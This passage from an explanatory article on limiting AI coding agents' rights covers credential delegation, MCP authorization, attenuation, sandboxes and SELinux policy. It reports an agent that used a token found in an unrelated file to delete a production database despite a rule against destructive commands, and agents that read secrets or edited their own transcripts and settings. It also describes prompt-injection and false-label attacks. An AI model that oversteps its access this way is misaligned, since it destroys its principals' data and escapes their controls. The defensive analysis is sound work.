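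The path check therefore applied only to one tool, not to the whole process. Li and colleagues state this as a general conclusion about the three products, but their results support it most clearly for bypass mode. In the two stricter modes, Claude Code's request for approval and Codex CLI's sandbox worked. The kernel enforces that sandbox on the process, a kind of limit that the file tools lack.

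Another experiment changed a file between the agent's read and its write. In scripted runs, only Claude Code's own write tool detected the change, while the other write tools and the shell overwrote the newer contents. In all 69 valid runs with the real model, the newer contents survived without such a check because the model read the file again or added to it instead of replacing it.

Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the analysis had predicted. The experiments refined the descriptions of 7 others and reclassified 2 from missing to degraded. Other tests found that sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts, inherit its permissions, and that two of the products let an agent rewrite its own transcript. All three agents could also change their own settings files in bypass mode, but the researchers did not test whether the new settings took effect.

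### Confused deputies and plain errors

An agent is a confused deputy only when it uses a right that the requester lacks. Most of the 130 reports of wrong actions involve no such requester, because the user set the task and had the right to change the files. The same is true when an agent ignores an instruction or loses it from a long conversation. It is also true of Gemini CLI's agent, which got around a limit on its file tool but wrote only where its user could have written by hand.

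The 21 reports of prompt injection are confused-deputy cases if the author of the injected text counts as the requester. Li and colleagues take that view and call such an injection the confused deputy "in the original sense". The match is looser than they suggest, because a personal agent, unlike Hardy's compiler, has only one authority to use.

Attackers are probably involved in more than 21 of the reports, since 49 demonstrated a path for an attack, but an attack doesn't have to confuse the agent. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a project containing a malicious software package, and the package's own code runs under the user's ID and reads the SSH key directly. This is closer to a Trojan horse, a hostile program that somebody runs believing it is useful, than to a deputy acting on a stranger's request.

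Narrower rights would help with some of the remaining errors more than others. An agent confined to its project could not have erased a home directory. That limit would have prevented at most the 42% of harms that fell outside the project, and in practice fewer, because some tasks need files elsewhere, such as when a package manager installs software in shared folders. The other 58% happened inside the project, where a coding agent usually needs permission to write. For example, an agent that replaces working source code with placeholder text may be using only the rights its task requires.

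## Forwarded credentials: impersonation, delegation and keys left in files

Ana's summary has to reach the team's shared drive, which is on another machine. The file server there cannot inspect the process that sends the request, so it has to decide what to allow from what arrives over the network. That normally includes a credential, which is a proof of identity or permission, such as a login session, ticket, key or token. An agent that works beyond the laptop usually uses its user's credential. How the agent gets that credential affects whom the server identifies it as, how much it can do and for how long.

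### How a file server identifies the caller

Many Unix networks share folders through the Network File System (NFS). When a process on Ana's laptop opens a file on the shared drive, the laptop's kernel turns the system call into requests to the server. In the traditional configuration, AUTH_SYS, the kernel includes the process's user and group numbers in each request. The server checks these numbers against the file's permissions, although nothing in the request proves that they are true.

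The server can limit which machines may connect, and it usually treats requests from root as coming from an unprivileged account. Beyond that, it relies on the administrator of every connected machine. If Ana has administrator rights on her laptop, a program that gains those rights can send requests under a colleague's number. An agent that can run commands as root could therefore change server files that Ana cannot.

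NFS can instead use Kerberos, a login system with a central server that shares a secret key with each user and each service. It works in four steps:

1. Ana logs in, and the central server gives her laptop a ticket-granting ticket, which lets it request other tickets without her password.
2. When Ana first uses the shared drive, the laptop presents this ticket and asks for one for the file server.
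3. The central server issues a ticket that contains Ana's name and a temporary session key, encrypted so that only the file server can read it. It sends the laptop its own copy of the session key.
4. The laptop sends the ticket to the file server with a message that only a holder of the session key could have produced. The file server decrypts the ticket and checks the message.

A laptop can no longer impersonate a colleague just by sending that colleague's user ID, because it has no ticket in the colleague's name. But Kerberos does not distinguish Ana from her agent. On Linux, the NFS client normally looks up the ticket by the user ID of the calling process, so the agent's process uses Ana's ticket without handling it. The server identifies the caller as Ana in both configurations.

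### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates a user when it acts with the user's credential and the receiving system can identify only the user. In delegation, the agent acts under a credential that names both the user and the agent. Most of the usual arrangements are impersonation:

| How the agent holds the rights | Whom the server identifies | What limits the use |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own login session | Ana | The life of the session and its tickets |
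| A copied key or token | Ana, or the account the key belongs to | Expiry or revocation, if any |
| A forwarded SSH agent | Ana | The life of the connection |
| A forwarded Kerberos ticket | Ana | The ticket's expiry |
| Constrained delegation | Ana, sometimes with a list of intermediaries | An administrator's list of services |
| Token exchange with an actor | Ana and the agent | Whatever the new token specifies |

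An SSH agent is a small program, with no language model in it, that keeps private keys in memory and signs login challenges on request. If Ana logs in to a second machine with forwarding switched on, programs there can send challenges back to her laptop for signing. The key never leaves the laptop, so nobody can copy it from the second machine. But while the connection lasts, any process running there as Ana or as root can request signatures and use them to log in to every other machine that accepts her key. Ana can set the SSH agent to ask her before each signature, and versions since 2022 can restrict which machines it signs for.

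If Ana forwards her Kerberos ticket-granting ticket to a program, that program can request tickets in her name for every service she uses until the forwarded ticket expires.

Constrained delegation, a Microsoft extension to Kerberos, restricts services that act for many users, such as a web application that opens their files. An administrator lists the services that the application may contact on users' behalf. When the application presents the ticket a user sent it, the central server issues a ticket in that user's name only for a service on the list. The list doesn't restrict operations, so the application can do everything on a listed file server that the user can.

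Token exchange comes from OAuth, the framework through which web services issue tokens to programs. The internet standard RFC 8693 lets a program trade one token for another and has separate fields for two parties. The subject token represents the person for whom the program acts, and the actor token represents the program. An authorization server, the service that issues tokens, checks them and can return a token with contents like these:

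```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "team-storage",
  "scope": "files:write",
  "exp": 1796490000
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject, `act` the actor, `aud` the service that should accept the token, `scope` the permitted operations and `exp` the expiry time. With this token, the storage service can apply a rule, such as a ban on deletions, to the agent but not to Ana. Under impersonation, it cannot do this because it cannot distinguish the agent's requests from Ana's.

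The standard does not guarantee this protection. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without it can produce a token that names only Ana. The authorization server also decides whether the new token carries fewer rights than the old one. If the invoice agent hands work to another agent, the new token can list both agents. Under the standard, however, services should base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A token can therefore record a long chain in which no step limited the next. Most traditional file servers cannot use such tokens, since an ordinary NFS request names only one caller.

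### Why a tool server may not pass on a client's token

Many harnesses connect to online services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the harness contains an MCP client that calls them. Suppose Ana's firm runs an MCP server in front of its online storage. Her harness gets a token for the MCP server, which then has to call the storage service. In the simplest design, the server would forward her token unchanged.

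The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, forbids MCP servers to forward a client's token to another service. To call that service, the server must use a separate token from the service's own authorization server. An MCP server must also reject any token that was not issued specifically for it. This check relies on the token's audience, the service for which the token is valid, so the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the intended MCP server whenever they request a token.

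The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use its tokens at the others. Forwarding can also bypass controls that depend on the token's audience, such as limits on the number of requests. The storage service may log a request under a different identity from that of the MCP server that sent it. It may also assume that the MCP server has checked a token that the server only forwarded.

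The separate token removes these problems but can create another, depending on whose rights it carries. If it represents Ana, the storage service can still apply her permissions. If it belongs to an account that the MCP server uses for every employee, the server is in the same position as Hardy's compiler and must check each request against the caller's permissions. The ban on passthrough allows either arrangement.

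MCP's documentation describes a confused deputy problem involving consent. Some MCP servers use one fixed client identity with an outside service, whichever program is calling them. The outside service may remember that Ana approved that identity and not ask her again, even if the new caller is an attacker's program. The specification now requires these servers to obtain consent for each calling program. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as a security-hardening pass that turned the lessons of such failures into firm requirements.

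These rules don't cover every MCP server, because authorization is optional in MCP and the detailed procedure applies to servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages with the harness through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it receives when it starts.

The procedure for obtaining more access also tends to broaden a token's permissions. Clients should request only the scopes they need, and the specification's examples include `files:read` and `files:write`. If a client with read access tries to write, the server can refuse and name the missing scope. The client should then request a token that covers both its previous scopes and the new one, so that it keeps access it needs elsewhere. An agent that needed to write once may therefore keep write access for the rest of the session, unless the client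 or the authorization server drops it.

### When reading a file adds rights

An agent's authority can grow while it works, because some of the files it can read contain credentials. Let A₀ be the privileges the agent has at the start. For any set of privileges A, let K(A) be the credentials that A allows the agent to read, and let R(k) be the privileges that credential k gives its holder. Then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ ⋃ R(k), taken over every k in K(Aₙ)

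The agent's full authority is the set of permissions it has once another round adds nothing. Ana's agent starts with permission to read her SSH key. In the next round it gains everything she can do on the machines that accept the key, and those machines may hold further keys. The formula assumes that the agent can reach these services over the network and that the credential alone is enough to use them. Making all of Ana's files read-only would not stop the growth, because the agent only needs to read a credential to use it.

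A credential in a file had this effect at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 24 April 2026. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) retells, with quotations, a long post about it by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

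The agent did not have permission to delete volumes, so it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request with that token deleted the volume in about nine seconds. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

Accounts of the token differ. Crane's post, which Readwise reproduces, describes a command-line token the team had created for routine work on domain names, and says they would never have stored it if they had known it could delete production volumes. The AI Incident Database mentions only a broadly scoped API token, while Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, refers to a long-lived token on disk. gu-log reports Crane's complaint that users could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, whereas Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, from broad to narrow.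 It is therefore unclear whether PocketOS could have stored a weaker token, but the one it stored allowed the deletion. Abdelwahab notes that an automated build job would have received the same answer as the agent.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it cited a rule it had broken against running destructive commands. A model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the model acted. The reply does suggest that the agent's instructions included the rule and that the rule had no effect.

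When Crane posted, the latest recoverable backup was three months old. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* later reported, citing Crane and Railway, that the data had been restored. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already were.

By Crane's account, this was not a confused deputy problem, because no outsider asked for the deletion and the volume belonged to the company the agent was working for. The agent also stayed within its file permissions when it opened the file. Those permissions controlled who could read the text in the file, but anyone who had that text could also use it to delete a database on another company's computers.

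An agent may still be able to read credentials that have been moved out of files. Li and colleagues found that, under all three harnesses they tested, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, including API keys. Local MCP servers are also meant to take their credentials from environment variables. When the researchers asked each agent to read one of these secrets, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, since none of the harnesses blocked the read.

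### Passing on fewer rights

The alternative to handing over a user's whole credential is attenuation, which means passing on fewer rights than one holds. For a user with rights U and a task that needs rights T, the agent should receive:

A = U ∩ T

The intersection keeps the agent from doing anything the user could not do and removes user rights the task does not need. The organisation that configures the agent can add its own limit. Surapani and colleagues call this organisation the operator and treat it as a separate principal whose policy can prohibit what a user requests. If P is the set of rights the policy allows, the agent receives U ∩ P ∩ T.

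Three further conditions restrict when, where and by whom a credential can be used. An expiry time limits how long a stolen token remains useful. An audience restricts it to one service. Proof of possession ties it to a cryptographic key, and the caller has to show that it holds the key. Without that last condition the token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. A service that applies all the conditions allows operation o on resource r only if:

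- (o, r) is among the token's rights;
- the service is the token's audience;
- the token has not expired;
- the caller proves that it holds the token's key.

If the line in Ana's invoice led her agent to copy such a token into the summary, a thief without the key could not use it. But if the line led the agent to misuse the token, the agent would pass the last three tests as the legitimate holder, and only the limit on rights could stop it. Gallo points out that binding a token to its holder establishes who is presenting it, but not whether this use belongs to the request that the holder is handling.

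An authorization server can narrow a credential by issuing a weaker token. Some token formats also let the holder do this without contacting the server. A macaroon, for example, is a token with a chain of restrictions and a signature computed with a keyed hash function, H. The issuer has a secret key K and computes s₀ = H(K, identifier). To add the restriction "read only", the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, "read only") and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁. The service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation to check the signature. The recipient can add more restrictions but cannot remove the first one, because that would require computing s₀ from s₁, which is infeasible.

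A restricted credential limits the recipient only if the recipient cannot get the original. If Ana's harness gives the agent a restricted token but leaves her full token in a readable file, the agent gains her full authority as soon as it reads that file.

### A chain with three parties

Suppose Ana's agent starts a sub-agent to extract the figures from the invoices. The relevant rights are:

- Ana's rights: U = {(read, invoices), (delete, invoices), (write, summary), (read, price list), (read, cloud credentials)}
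- Rights the agent requests: T₁ = {(read, invoices), (write, summary), (read, purchase orders)}
- Rights the sub-agent requests: T₂ = {(read, invoices), (read, price list)}

Attenuation then gives:

- Agent: A = U ∩ T₁ = {(read, invoices), (write, summary)}
- Sub-agent: S = A ∩ T₂ = {(read, invoices)}

The agent does not receive access to the purchase orders, because Ana has none. The sub-agent does not receive access to the price list even though Ana can read it, because her agent never had that right to pass on. In Gallo's model, a right that is lost at one step cannot return later in the chain. If the sub-agent needs the price list, somebody has to make a new grant from Ana's original rights.

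The sub-agent now reads the supplier's hidden instruction, but it cannot open the cloud credentials or write to the shared drive. It could do both if it had inherited all of Ana's rights. Attenuation limits what each party can do but not what it tells another party, so the sub-agent can still return a false total, which the agent may put in the summary.

A right may also change meaning when it passes from one system to another. Ana's laptop identifies the summary by its path, while an online storage service may offer only `files:write` for the whole drive. Gallo represents the conversion between systems as a function, τ, and requires each step's rights to stay within the translation of the previous step's rights: Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ τ(Cᵢ). If τ turns permission to write one summary into permission to write every file, the chain satisfies the rule, but the sub-agent or service still gets far too much access.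 Gallo classes this as a mistake in the policy and does not try to detect it.

Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation chains can also branch and merge, for instance when one sub-agent works for two people. If the sub-agent held the combined rights of Ana and a colleague, it could use the colleague's access to answer Ana. Gallo's rule allows it to hold both sets of rights, but a service must check each action only against the rights of the person whose request led to it.

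### What sub-agents receive in practice

Current coding agents do not narrow rights in this way by default. Li and colleagues tested three products in three permission modes, with five runs of each combination. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. The researchers checked only such writes, so sub-agents may not inherit every other right. They also note that Claude Code's documentation describes sub-agents with independent permissions, so a user may be able to restrict them there.

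The same experiment examined how a parent agent learns which sub-agent wrote a report. The researchers had the sub-agent put a false sender label in its own text. Claude Code and Gemini CLI kept the false label distinguishable from the real one, but Codex CLI did not. The researchers did not measure whether the false label changed what the parent did next.

Toolkits for building agents leave most of this work to developers. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in limits on delegation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. They judged MCP from its specification and concluded that it gives partial protection through token audiences and short-lived tokens, but neither narrows rights at each step nor records the chain of agents.

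They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. It exchanges each token for a narrower one tied to the agent that receives it, and checks every tool call outside the model. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 with an unrestricted bearer token. Both numbers follow largely from the set-up, because the assigned tasks averaged 1.5 actions and the simulated environment contained 8,100. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, which suggests that speed is not an obstacle. Whether people can describe real tasks in such narrow permissions remains untested. Both researchers work for a company that sells a product of this kind.

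Dantuluri and Sundi also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but its checks can block only those that need access beyond what the agent was granted.

They compared existing standards with the properties that such a chain needs. SPIFFE, one of these standards, gives each running program a cryptographic identity that changes automatically. The judgements rest on their own reading of the specifications:

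| Standard | Records who delegated to whom | Narrows rights at each step | Ties the token to its holder | Limits its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual TLS and DPoP, two forms of proof of possession | No | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

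As of August 2026, they found no standard profile that combined all four properties with a check outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, also lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on. A combined profile would help only at services that accept such tokens. On Ana's laptop, the kernel would still use the user ID to decide whether a process may open a file, including any file that holds a token.

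## File permissions, separate accounts and sandboxes

The permissions Ana sets on her own files cannot restrain an agent running under her user ID, because the agent can change them back. Permissions that a file's owner can set and undo are called discretionary access control. They help against an agent only if the kernel can distinguish the agent's process from Ana's other processes. For this, the agent must either run under a different account or have its process give up some of Ana's rights before it starts work.

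| How the agent runs | What the kernel checks | Access to Ana's SSH key | Owner of new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ana | Ana's permissions | Yes | Ana |
| Under its own account | That account's permissions | Only if Ana grants it | The agent's account |
| As Ana, with rights given up | Ana's permissions and the limits on the process | Only if the limits leave it in reach | Ana |

### A separate account for the agent

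An administrator could create an account called `ana-agent` on the laptop and start the agent under it. The permission bits on the SSH key give access only to Ana, so the agent can no longer read it. Ana can give the new account access to individual folders with an access list, which adds entries for named users and groups to the nine permission bits. One entry can let `ana-agent` read the invoices but not change them. The account also needs search permission on each directory above the invoices folder. Because it is an ordinary account, it cannot read API keys from the environment variables of Ana's processes.

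Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of this arrangement for Windows. Each agent gets its own account, and Windows can give that account read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user chooses whether to allow this access always, never or only after a prompt, and the choice applies to all six folders. If Ana kept her invoices in Documents, an agent with permission to read them could also overwrite everything else there.

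A separate account changes who owns the agent's output. The summary would belong to `ana-agent`, which makes the agent's work easier to identify but can leave Ana unable to edit it. As the owner, the agent could also give everybody on the machine access to the file. Ana could delete the summary if she can write to its folder, but on Linux only an administrator can transfer ownership to her.

The usual remedy is a group that contains both accounts. On Linux, new files in a folder with the setgid bit inherit the folder's group. The process that creates a file also has a umask, a list of permissions to leave off new files. A common umask leaves off group write permission, so Ana could read the summary but still not change it.

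Group membership can also give the agent more access than Ana intended. If she adds `ana-agent` to the accounting group to let it use one folder, it gains access to everything else the group can open. A new group with only her account and the agent's avoids this. Permissions granted to everybody also apply to the agent. Microsoft notes that its agent accounts can use any folder open to all authenticated users.

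### Separate accounts in Codex on Windows

OpenAI's Codex combines separate accounts with a restriction on the process. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that commands run under a write-restricted token, a Windows object that holds a process's identity and rights. Every write has to pass two checks:

1. The account that runs the command must have permission to write.
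2. At least one identifier on a list attached to the token must also have permission.

The list contains the login session, the group Everyone and an identifier that Codex creates for its sandbox. Codex gives this identifier write access to the workspace and any other folders the user has chosen. Because Everyone is on the list, writes to any folder where every account has write access should also pass both checks.

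The first version of OpenAI's sandbox ran the agent's commands under the user's own account with a restricted token. It limited writes, but programs could ignore the environment variables it used to block network access. Windows Firewall could not apply a rule to the restricted token alone, so the developers created two local accounts and blocked outbound traffic for one of them. This newer design needs an administrator at set-up, and OpenAI keeps the older one as a weaker fallback.

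The new accounts could not initially read the user's profile, so many ordinary commands would have failed. The set-up program therefore grants them read access to the profile and several system folders. Wiesen says the sandbox is meant to read whatever the user can. The separate account helps Codex control writes and network traffic, but this read access removes most of the protection the account could have given to secrets.

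### Giving up rights before the work starts

A process can run under Ana's user ID and still have fewer rights than she has. One way is to open files in advance, since Linux checks a file's permissions only when a process opens it. A harness could open the invoices for reading, then start a small program that receives only the resulting file descriptors.

Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system, enforces this arrangement. Once a process enters capability mode, it can no longer open files by their ordinary paths. It works through file descriptors that it already holds or that another process sends it, and each descriptor can be restricted, for example to reading only. An invoice parser in this mode could not open Ana's credentials, whatever instructions the invoice contained. Tools such as git and Python constantly look up files by path, so they would need changes to run in this mode.

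A mount-based sandbox instead gives the process a different view of the file system. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, builds a directory tree from chosen folders and can make some of them read-only. If the tree leaves out Ana's `.ssh` folder, a command in the sandbox can't reach her key. Containers use the same kernel feature, usually with their own copy of the system's programs. Zhong and colleagues point out that Bubblewrap and Docker build the view at launch, so changing which folders are exposed means rebuilding the sandbox.

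Landlock, which entered the Linux kernel in 2021, lets a process restrict itself without an administrator's help. The process lists the folders it will still need and the operations allowed in each, and the kernel applies the list to it and its descendants. The process can add further restrictions but never remove one. If U is the set of rights that come from the user and L₁ to Lₙ are the sets that successive restrictions allow, the process is left with:

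A = U ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

Each new term can only make A smaller. If a command turns out to need another folder, the harness has to restart it under a looser rule. The harness must therefore run outside the restriction, so a program that takes over the harness also escapes the restriction.

Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, tested Landlock for websites that run scientific software on strangers' input. Attempts to gain administrator rights failed, and a shell started from inside a text editor remained confined. But a confined process could still find out whether a guessed file name existed in a forbidden folder, and Landlock left UDP traffic unrestricted. Files opened before the restriction began also stayed open, so a harness that has opened a credentials file must close it before confining itself.

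Seccomp, an older Linux mechanism, filters system calls. It can block whole types of call, such as those that create UDP connections or rearrange mounts. It cannot enforce rules about folders, because a program passes a path as an address in memory and the filter cannot read what is stored there. Brandt and colleagues therefore recommend using seccomp alongside Landlock.

### Links and changes after a check

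Several paths can lead to the same file. A symbolic link redirects a lookup to another path, while a hard link gives a file a second name. If a harness checks only that a path begins with the invoice folder, a link inside that folder can take the operation to Ana's SSH key. In the case of the 48,218 deleted files, Windows junctions caused the same kind of mismatch between a path and its actual target. Permission bits are safer because they belong to the file and apply whichever path is used.

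Sandbox developers have to handle links case by case. On macOS, if a forbidden path passes through a symbolic link, Claude Code's sandbox also forbids the real location. If a link appears at the path of a protected settings file during a session, the sandbox blocks writes to the link's target, but Anthropic says the block takes effect only from the next command.

Rules can also cover more or less than the path in the settings suggests. In Cursor, a user can allow reads of all Markdown files in a folder with a pattern such as `~/notes/*.md`. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, sandboxed commands cannot match such patterns, so they get read access to the whole folder. On Linux, Claude Code blocks writes to a file that does not exist yet by temporarily putting an empty read-only file in its place.

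The result of a file check can be out of date by the time the operation runs. Suppose the harness confirms that `summary.txt` is an ordinary file in the workspace and then opens it for writing. If a background process replaces the file with a link after the check but before the file is opened, the harness writes to the link's target, which may be outside the workspace. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. An agent can accidentally make such a race possible, because a program started by an earlier command may still be running during the next check.

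The harness can avoid this race by opening the file, checking what the descriptor refers to, and then using that same descriptor. It can also leave the access decision to the kernel, which looks up and checks the file as part of opening it.

### Sandlock's division of work

The same race affects sandboxes that pause a system call until another program, the supervisor, approves or denies it. The supervisor reads the call's arguments from the calling process's memory. If it approves the call, the kernel may read those arguments again, and another thread can change them between the two reads.

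*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reduces the problem by sending as few decisions as possible to the supervisor. This Linux sandbox uses Landlock and seccomp for every rule it can settle before the command starts. These rules cover the folders a command may read or write, TCP ports, communication with other processes and system calls that are never allowed. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as connecting to a named host, passing arguments to a new program or making file writes that the user wants to hold for review.

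For network connections, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so a later change in the process's memory has no effect. Before it inspects the arguments of a new program, it freezes every task that could alter them. If it cannot freeze them all, Sandlock refuses the call. The supervisor does not inspect paths, because Landlock enforces the path rules.

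Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command in the developers' tests, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. A rule about a named host increased the time for a small network exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still negligible compared with a call to a language model.

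Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten of its developers' tests of forbidden and permitted actions. The tests checked only basic operation on one machine, so they are not evidence that it withstands a determined attacker. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not protect against flaws in the kernel. Its memory and process limits are weaker than the kernel's own against hostile programs. Wang and Zheng also warn that a rule blocking a program by name is easy to evade, because the program can run under another name.

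Sandlock can divide a task into stages with different rights, connected by a pipe. In Ana's case, one stage could read the invoices without network access or permission to write to the shared drive, and another could write the summary without seeing the invoices. The hidden instruction would then reach only the stage that cannot send anything out. Like a sub-agent with narrowed rights, that stage could still pass a false total to the second stage.

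### Default settings in coding agents

Ana's protection depends on the product she uses. The defaults below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* and the documentation of Cursor and Claude Code. The last three columns apply to shell commands when the sandbox is on.

| Product | Sandbox | Writes allowed | Reads allowed | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Almost everywhere | Off |
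| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, where the command supports it | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Outside the workspace too | The user's list of sites plus a built-in list |
| Claude Code | Off | Working folder and a temporary folder, except protected paths | Almost everywhere, including credential files | No sites until the user or a classifier approves them |
| Copilot CLI | Off | Working folder, temporary folders, git metadata and some caches | The repository and selected system and tool folders | Internet on, local network off |

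Zhong and colleagues list Gemini CLI's sandbox as optional and found none in OpenCode. Zed, a code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, blocking network requests and any changes to files outside the project. OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode when a folder has no version control, as is probably the case for Ana's invoices.

Most of these defaults are better at preventing changes to files than at preventing secrets from being read. Since October 2026, Cursor has offered a stricter setting that asks before the agent reads outside the workspace, but it is not the default. Cursor's built-in list of permitted sites includes github.com, where anybody can create an account and receive data. For this reason, Anthropic warns against allowing that site.

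Copilot and Claude Code can also give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real credential. A local proxy then inserts the real credential into requests to approved sites. Copilot does this by default for git and GitHub's command-line tool when its sandbox is on, while Claude Code needs extra configuration. The command cannot copy the real credential into a summary, but it can still use the credential to change or delete data at an approved site.

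People may turn off a sandbox that blocks too much. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes stopped test suites and project builds, and users turned them off because of repeated requests to rerun commands outside them. At Cursor, the model kept retrying blocked commands unchanged. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how Cursor's developers changed the harness to name the restriction and sometimes suggest that the agent ask for more access. It also reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which measures convenience rather than safety.

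Users can easily miss that a command is running outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that lets a command run without a prompt also lets it run again outside the sandbox without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed the setting. The sandbox is unavailable on Windows itself, as opposed to Linux running inside Windows.

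### Harm inside the boundary

Some files inside a sandbox control programs that run outside it. If a sandboxed command changed a git hook in Ana's project, the hook would run with all her rights the next time she used git herself. Codex therefore makes the `.git` folder read-only, and Claude Code blocks changes to hooks, shell start-up files and its own settings. Zed does not let its agent request write access to `.git`. Docker's sandbox gives the agent the whole project folder, including its hooks, so the container protects the rest of the laptop only until Ana runs an altered file outside it.

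A working sandbox may not prevent Ana's original problem either. Suppose she uses Codex's default limits in the invoice folder and adds the team's folder so the agent can save the summary there. The agent can still read the cloud credentials, because the default limits allow reads almost everywhere, and it could write them into the summary. Blocking the network does not prevent this, because the shared drive appears to the command as an ordinary folder and the kernel sends the data to the file server. To stop the leak, Ana would have to block reads of the credentials as well.

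A working sandbox limits its processes to the operations it permits, which may include some that the task does not require. A tighter sandbox permits fewer of these unneeded operations, but it cannot prevent misuse of the operations that the task does require, such as writing a false total in the summary.

Asking Ana for approval does not automatically close this gap. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval, which determines whether an action may run without confirmation, from sandboxing, which determines what a process can access. Neither establishes that the action is the one she asked for. If the agent has write access to the invoice folder and replaces an invoice with an empty file, the kernel treats the change like any other permitted write.

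## Mandatory access control: rules that the user's programs cannot change

Ana's agent can undo the permissions she sets on her files, because those permissions are discretionary. Mandatory access control (MAC) takes decisions about access away from users and their programs. *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998), a paper from the US National Security Agency, calls a policy mandatory if an administrator tightly controls both the rules and the security attributes they refer to, such as labels on files. It calls a policy discretionary if ordinary users can help set either.

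*Mandatory access control (MAC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that a program with access to information may not pass it to unauthorised parties, grant its privileges to others, or change the rules or attributes. An organisation can exempt named programs, which the entry calls trusted subjects.

Loscocco and colleagues argue that mandatory rules help even if Ana is the administrator of her own laptop, because the rules can separate her ordinary role from her administrator role. Programs she starts in her ordinary role can't change the rules, but she can change them by switching to her administrator role. With Landlock, a process instead chooses its own limits and then can't undo them.

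### A small SELinux policy

SELinux, a mandatory system built into the Linux kernel, gives every process and file a label called a security context. The most important part of the label is the type, which for a process is also called its domain. Rules list what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel refuses everything else. *Concepts* (2006), a chapter of an SELinux textbook, stresses that the rules apply even to root.

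A policy for Ana's agent could use the domain `agent_t`, the type `docs_t` for her documents and the type `secrets_t` for her SSH key and cloud credentials. Her own programs run in `user_t`. The agent writes its summary to a folder of type `output_t` on the laptop. These are the main rules, though a working policy would need many more, for instance for shared libraries and the network:

```
type_transition user_t agent_exec_t : process agent_t;
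allow user_t  agent_exec_t : file { getattr read execute };
allow agent_t agent_exec_t : file entrypoint;
allow user_t  agent_t : process transition;

allow agent_t shell_exec_t : file { getattr open read execute execute_no_trans };

allow agent_t docs_t   : dir  { search open read };
allow agent_t docs_t   : file { getattr open read };
allow agent_t output_t : dir  { search write add_name };
allow agent_t output_t : file { getattr open create write };
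```

The first four lines move the harness into the agent's domain when Ana starts it. This change is a domain transition, and it needs three permissions:

1. Ana's domain may execute the harness's program file, which has the type `agent_exec_t`.
2. That file may serve as an entry point to `agent_t`.
3. Processes in `user_t` may change to `agent_t`.

The `type_transition` line makes the change automatic, but doesn't permit it. Without the three `allow` rules, the transition would fail.

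When the harness launches a shell and the shell starts a Python script, both stay in `agent_t`, because a new process keeps its parent's domain unless a transition occurs. No rule gives `agent_t` access to `secrets_t`, so none of these programs can open the SSH key, even though they all run under Ana's user ID. The agent can't change the permission bits on an invoice either, because the policy doesn't grant it the `setattr` permission.

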